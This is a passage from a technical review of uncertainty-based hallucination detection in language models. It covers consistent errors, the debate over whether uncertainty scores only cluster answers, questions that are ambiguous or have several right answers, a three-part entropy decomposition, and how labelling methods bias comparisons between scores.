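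Estimates of how common consistent errors are can look contradictory because they answer different questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on SQuAD were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, nearly half of the questions with unanimous samples had wrong answers. Both can be true of one model. Suppose 12% of its errors are always unanimous:

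| Test of 1,000 questions | Errors | Unanimous errors | Unanimous correct answers | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 200 | 24 | 700 | 3% |
| Hard | 800 | 96 | 100 | 49% |

A user who sees ten matching answers needs the last column, and it depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

Certainty is also different from knowledge, and *HACK* (2025) classifies errors by both. Kim and colleagues tested for knowledge by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B the same questions with different wording, instructions and decoding settings. With ten paraphrases per question, 36% of the errors recurred in every version, while for 62% the model answered correctly in at least one. But a single lucky guess was enough to put a question in the 62% group, where the median question got a right answer for only 13% to 17% of paraphrases.

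Most of the persistent errors disappeared when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Their share fell from 36% to 4%, while the share of questions on which the model gave no right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained, although results varied greatly among them. Adding the invitation takes almost no effort and seems worth trying before more elaborate methods.

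Some errors that look confident do come from failing to pool. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the step at which nine instruction-trained models start their final answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 at that step. That probability can be split between tokens such as "Saint", "St" and "C", so a model can give a wrong answer that has only one likely first token, as happened with "20 pages" under greedy decoding. Pooling corrects this unless the wrong answer has the larger total probability.

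### The charge that these scores only cluster answers

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without labelled examples. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly. Scores based on a similarity graph do so indirectly, because the graph's eigenvalues give a continuous estimate of how many separate groups it contains. Chen and colleagues argue that P(True) also clusters answers, because a model's hidden states for high-scoring answers lie close together.

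A clustering program can measure how compact its groups are, but not whether they correspond to anything real. Chen and colleagues conclude that these scores measure consistency and cannot detect a false answer that the model repeats.

If a model, when sampled, gives one answer with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.05 on each of two questions, a score computed only from these probabilities is the same for both questions, even if the more likely answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Telling the two cases apart requires further information, such as a search result, a second model or a classifier trained on known answers.

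The case for including P(True) is weaker. A visible separation in the hidden states shows that the model represents the two kinds of answer differently, but it would also do so if it could recognise correct answers. P(True) did better than chance on consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' tests, so it doesn't only measure agreement.

Chen and colleagues also compared which questions each score rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of science questions. The table gives the Jaccard similarities, with the value expected by chance for comparison:

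| Pair of scores | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy and graph eigenvalues | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Graph eigenvalues and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Two random selections | 0.05 | 0.18 |

If each score is used to pick 100 questions out of 1,000, a similarity of 0.08 means the sets share about 15 questions, compared with 10 by chance. A system that refused to answer the questions it was most uncertain about would therefore refuse very different ones depending on the score.

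The low overlap among the three scores is a problem for anyone choosing one, but it fits poorly with the claim that all three do the same thing. It doesn't show that the scores are bad, because two scores can each find different errors. This is why combining agreement with stated confidence worked so well for Del and colleagues. The figures also come from only one model and one dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues had already presented semantic entropy only as a way to detect confabulations, and had stated that it does not guarantee factual accuracy when a model's output is systematically wrong. That is a good answer to the charge that the method fails at its purpose. Chen and colleagues consider a similar defence, that uncertainty should measure a model's belief and not the truth, and reply that a score that indicates high confidence in a false answer is of little use for safety.

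The reply is persuasive because researchers usually test these scores against all errors, and systems use them to decide which answers to show. Farquhar and colleagues themselves count consistent errors as well as confabulations when they calculate AUROC. They reasonably treat the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat methods that can detect other kinds. But those methods may have been weak for other reasons, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the share of consistent errors grows as models improve.

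The limited claim therefore justifies the method but not a system that treats low entropy as evidence of truth. High entropy is a good reason to check an answer. The accuracy of low-entropy answers has to be measured on questions like those the system will receive.

Chen and colleagues propose judging scores by how many errors they catch at a very low false-alarm rate, such as one per 1,000 correct answers. This would penalise a score for missing either consistent errors or mild confabulations. Tan and colleagues' separate tests show more clearly which kind a score misses.

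### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is right, just as semantic confidence was low in the prime number example. If a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, the semantic entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it gives $N$ different right answers equally often, the entropy is $\ln N$. Pooling can't lower this, because the answers differ in meaning.

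*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one accepted any of several, and one lacked the details needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and edited them. The researchers compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They measured how well each score performed with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst first.

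| Score | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Length-normalised string entropy | 0.561 | 0.371 | 0.400 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All the scores did worse on average when the test included questions with several answers or missing details. Semantic entropy had almost no advantage over string entropy without length normalisation, so changing the kind of question mattered far more than pooling. Stated confidence lost the most on questions with several answers, although it can handle them in principle. It held up well for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B.

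Questions with missing details caused the opposite problem from questions with several answers. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A model that always takes "Who won the race?" to mean the same famous race will have entropy near zero, even if the user meant a different race.

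Whether a question looks ambiguous can depend on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book*, which has more than one film version. A model can identify two interpretations if it has information about two of the films. If it has information about only one, its answers are consistent because it lacks information about the others.

Studies disagree about how much ambiguity harms uncertainty scores. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that scores which worked well on unambiguous questions did little better than chance on ambiguous ones. *MAQA* (2024) found a much smaller drop in AUROC for ambiguous questions than for questions that clearly ask for several answers. The difference probably depends on whether the model notices the ambiguity and on which answers count as right.

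### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

A system that could identify the source of its uncertainty could ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and search or decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal for ambiguity helped predict errors from uncertainty, but the method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

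Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a more general method. It splits the entropy into three parts, with the same kind of algebra that separated wording from meaning:

$$H(C) = H(C \mid Z, \Theta) + I(C; Z \mid \Theta) + I(C; \Theta)$$

Here $C$ is the meaning of the answer, $Z$ is the question the user intended and $\Theta$ is the model, chosen from several. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the intended question and the model are both known. The second, called specification uncertainty, is the average reduction in entropy from learning what the user meant. The third measures disagreement between models.

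Suppose "Who won the race?" could refer to either of two races with equal probability, and the possible answers are Smith and Jones:

| Behaviour | Remaining uncertainty | About the question | Between models | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Smith for one race and Jones for the other | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | Ask which race |
| Smith or Jones equally often for both races | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | Search or decline |
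| One model always says Smith, another always Jones | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Use a better model |
| All models always say Jones, but Smith won both | 0 | 0 | 0 | None of the scores gives a warning |

Total semantic entropy is 0.69 in each of the first three rows, so the system couldn't choose what to do from that value alone. In the last row, all the models consistently make the same error, and splitting the entropy doesn't reveal it.

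To estimate the terms, Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of each question. A group of models then answered the clarified versions. The tests used three groups: two sets of fine-tuned Gemma models and one set of four different models. One dataset paired each of 1,000 passages with a damaged copy that lacked the key information. The other, AmbigQA, had 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 unambiguous ones. The table gives the range of AUROC values over the three groups of models:

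| Score | Finding damaged passages | Finding ambiguous questions | Finding errors, full passages | Finding errors, unambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Total entropy without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.77–0.84 |

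Specification uncertainty was best at finding questions that needed clarification. On AmbigQA, the total uncertainty computed without clarifications did no better than chance at this task. Splitting the uncertainty did not help with finding errors, where that total did better than the remaining uncertainty in every case. The split therefore seems most useful for deciding when to ask the user for clarification.

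It also depends on the quality of the clarifications. If none of the five matches what the user meant, the second term may be too low.

### When the labels favour a score

Every AUROC in these comparisons depends on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. These labels usually come from judging whether the answer matches a reference. This is another judgment of equivalence, and it can also be wrong.

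*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of label error. Errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method. If the same property of an answer affects both the label errors and the score, however, the AUROC can be too high or too low, and the ranking of methods can change.

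An answer's length can affect both its uncertainty score and whether it is marked right. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a program marks an answer right if its Rouge-L score is above 0.3, as Kuhn and colleagues' program did. "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is also correct, but its five extra words lower its score to 0.29, so the program marks it wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability, so an unpooled score seems to have detected an error.

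In an extreme case, a model might answer every question correctly, half the time in one word and half the time in a full sentence. The labels would mark all the full-sentence answers wrong. A score that only counted words would then have an AUROC of 1, although the model had made no errors.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect, using four models, four datasets and eight uncertainty scores. Changing only the labels changed the ranking of the scores. Answer length was a competitive score when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when language models judged correctness. Four people each marked 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other labelling methods did.

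Word-overlap labels that penalise long answers can distort comparisons between pooled and unpooled scores. They favour sequence probability without length normalisation, and could also favour semantic entropy weighted by sequence probabilities. A score based only on counts of meanings benefits less. These labels might therefore understate the value of pooling in some tests, but no single correction applies to all of them.

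Later work supports the move away from grading answers by word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that all methods' detection scores fell steeply when a language model, checked against human judgments, replaced word overlap. *CHORD* (2026) gives a language-model judge a list of acceptable answers and has it sort responses into correct, false and abstaining.

Abstentions need their own category because they are easy to detect. Kim and colleagues found that seven uncertainty-based detectors gave higher average scores to responses that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. If "I don't know" counts as an error, a detector can get a good result by finding responses whose uncertainty is already clear to the reader. Tan and colleagues avoided this by removing refusals, and a manual check of 300 of their labels found only one disagreement.

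Using the same language model to group the sampled answers and judge their correctness can bias the evaluation. Suppose the correct answer is KRAS G12C, the samples contain only G12C and G12D, and the model wrongly treats the two as equivalent. It would put them in one class, giving a semantic entropy of zero, and would also mark G12D as correct. The evaluation would then record G12D as a confident, correct answer. Using different models for grouping and judging reduces this risk, but models with similar training may still make the same mistake, so people need to check a sample of the labels.
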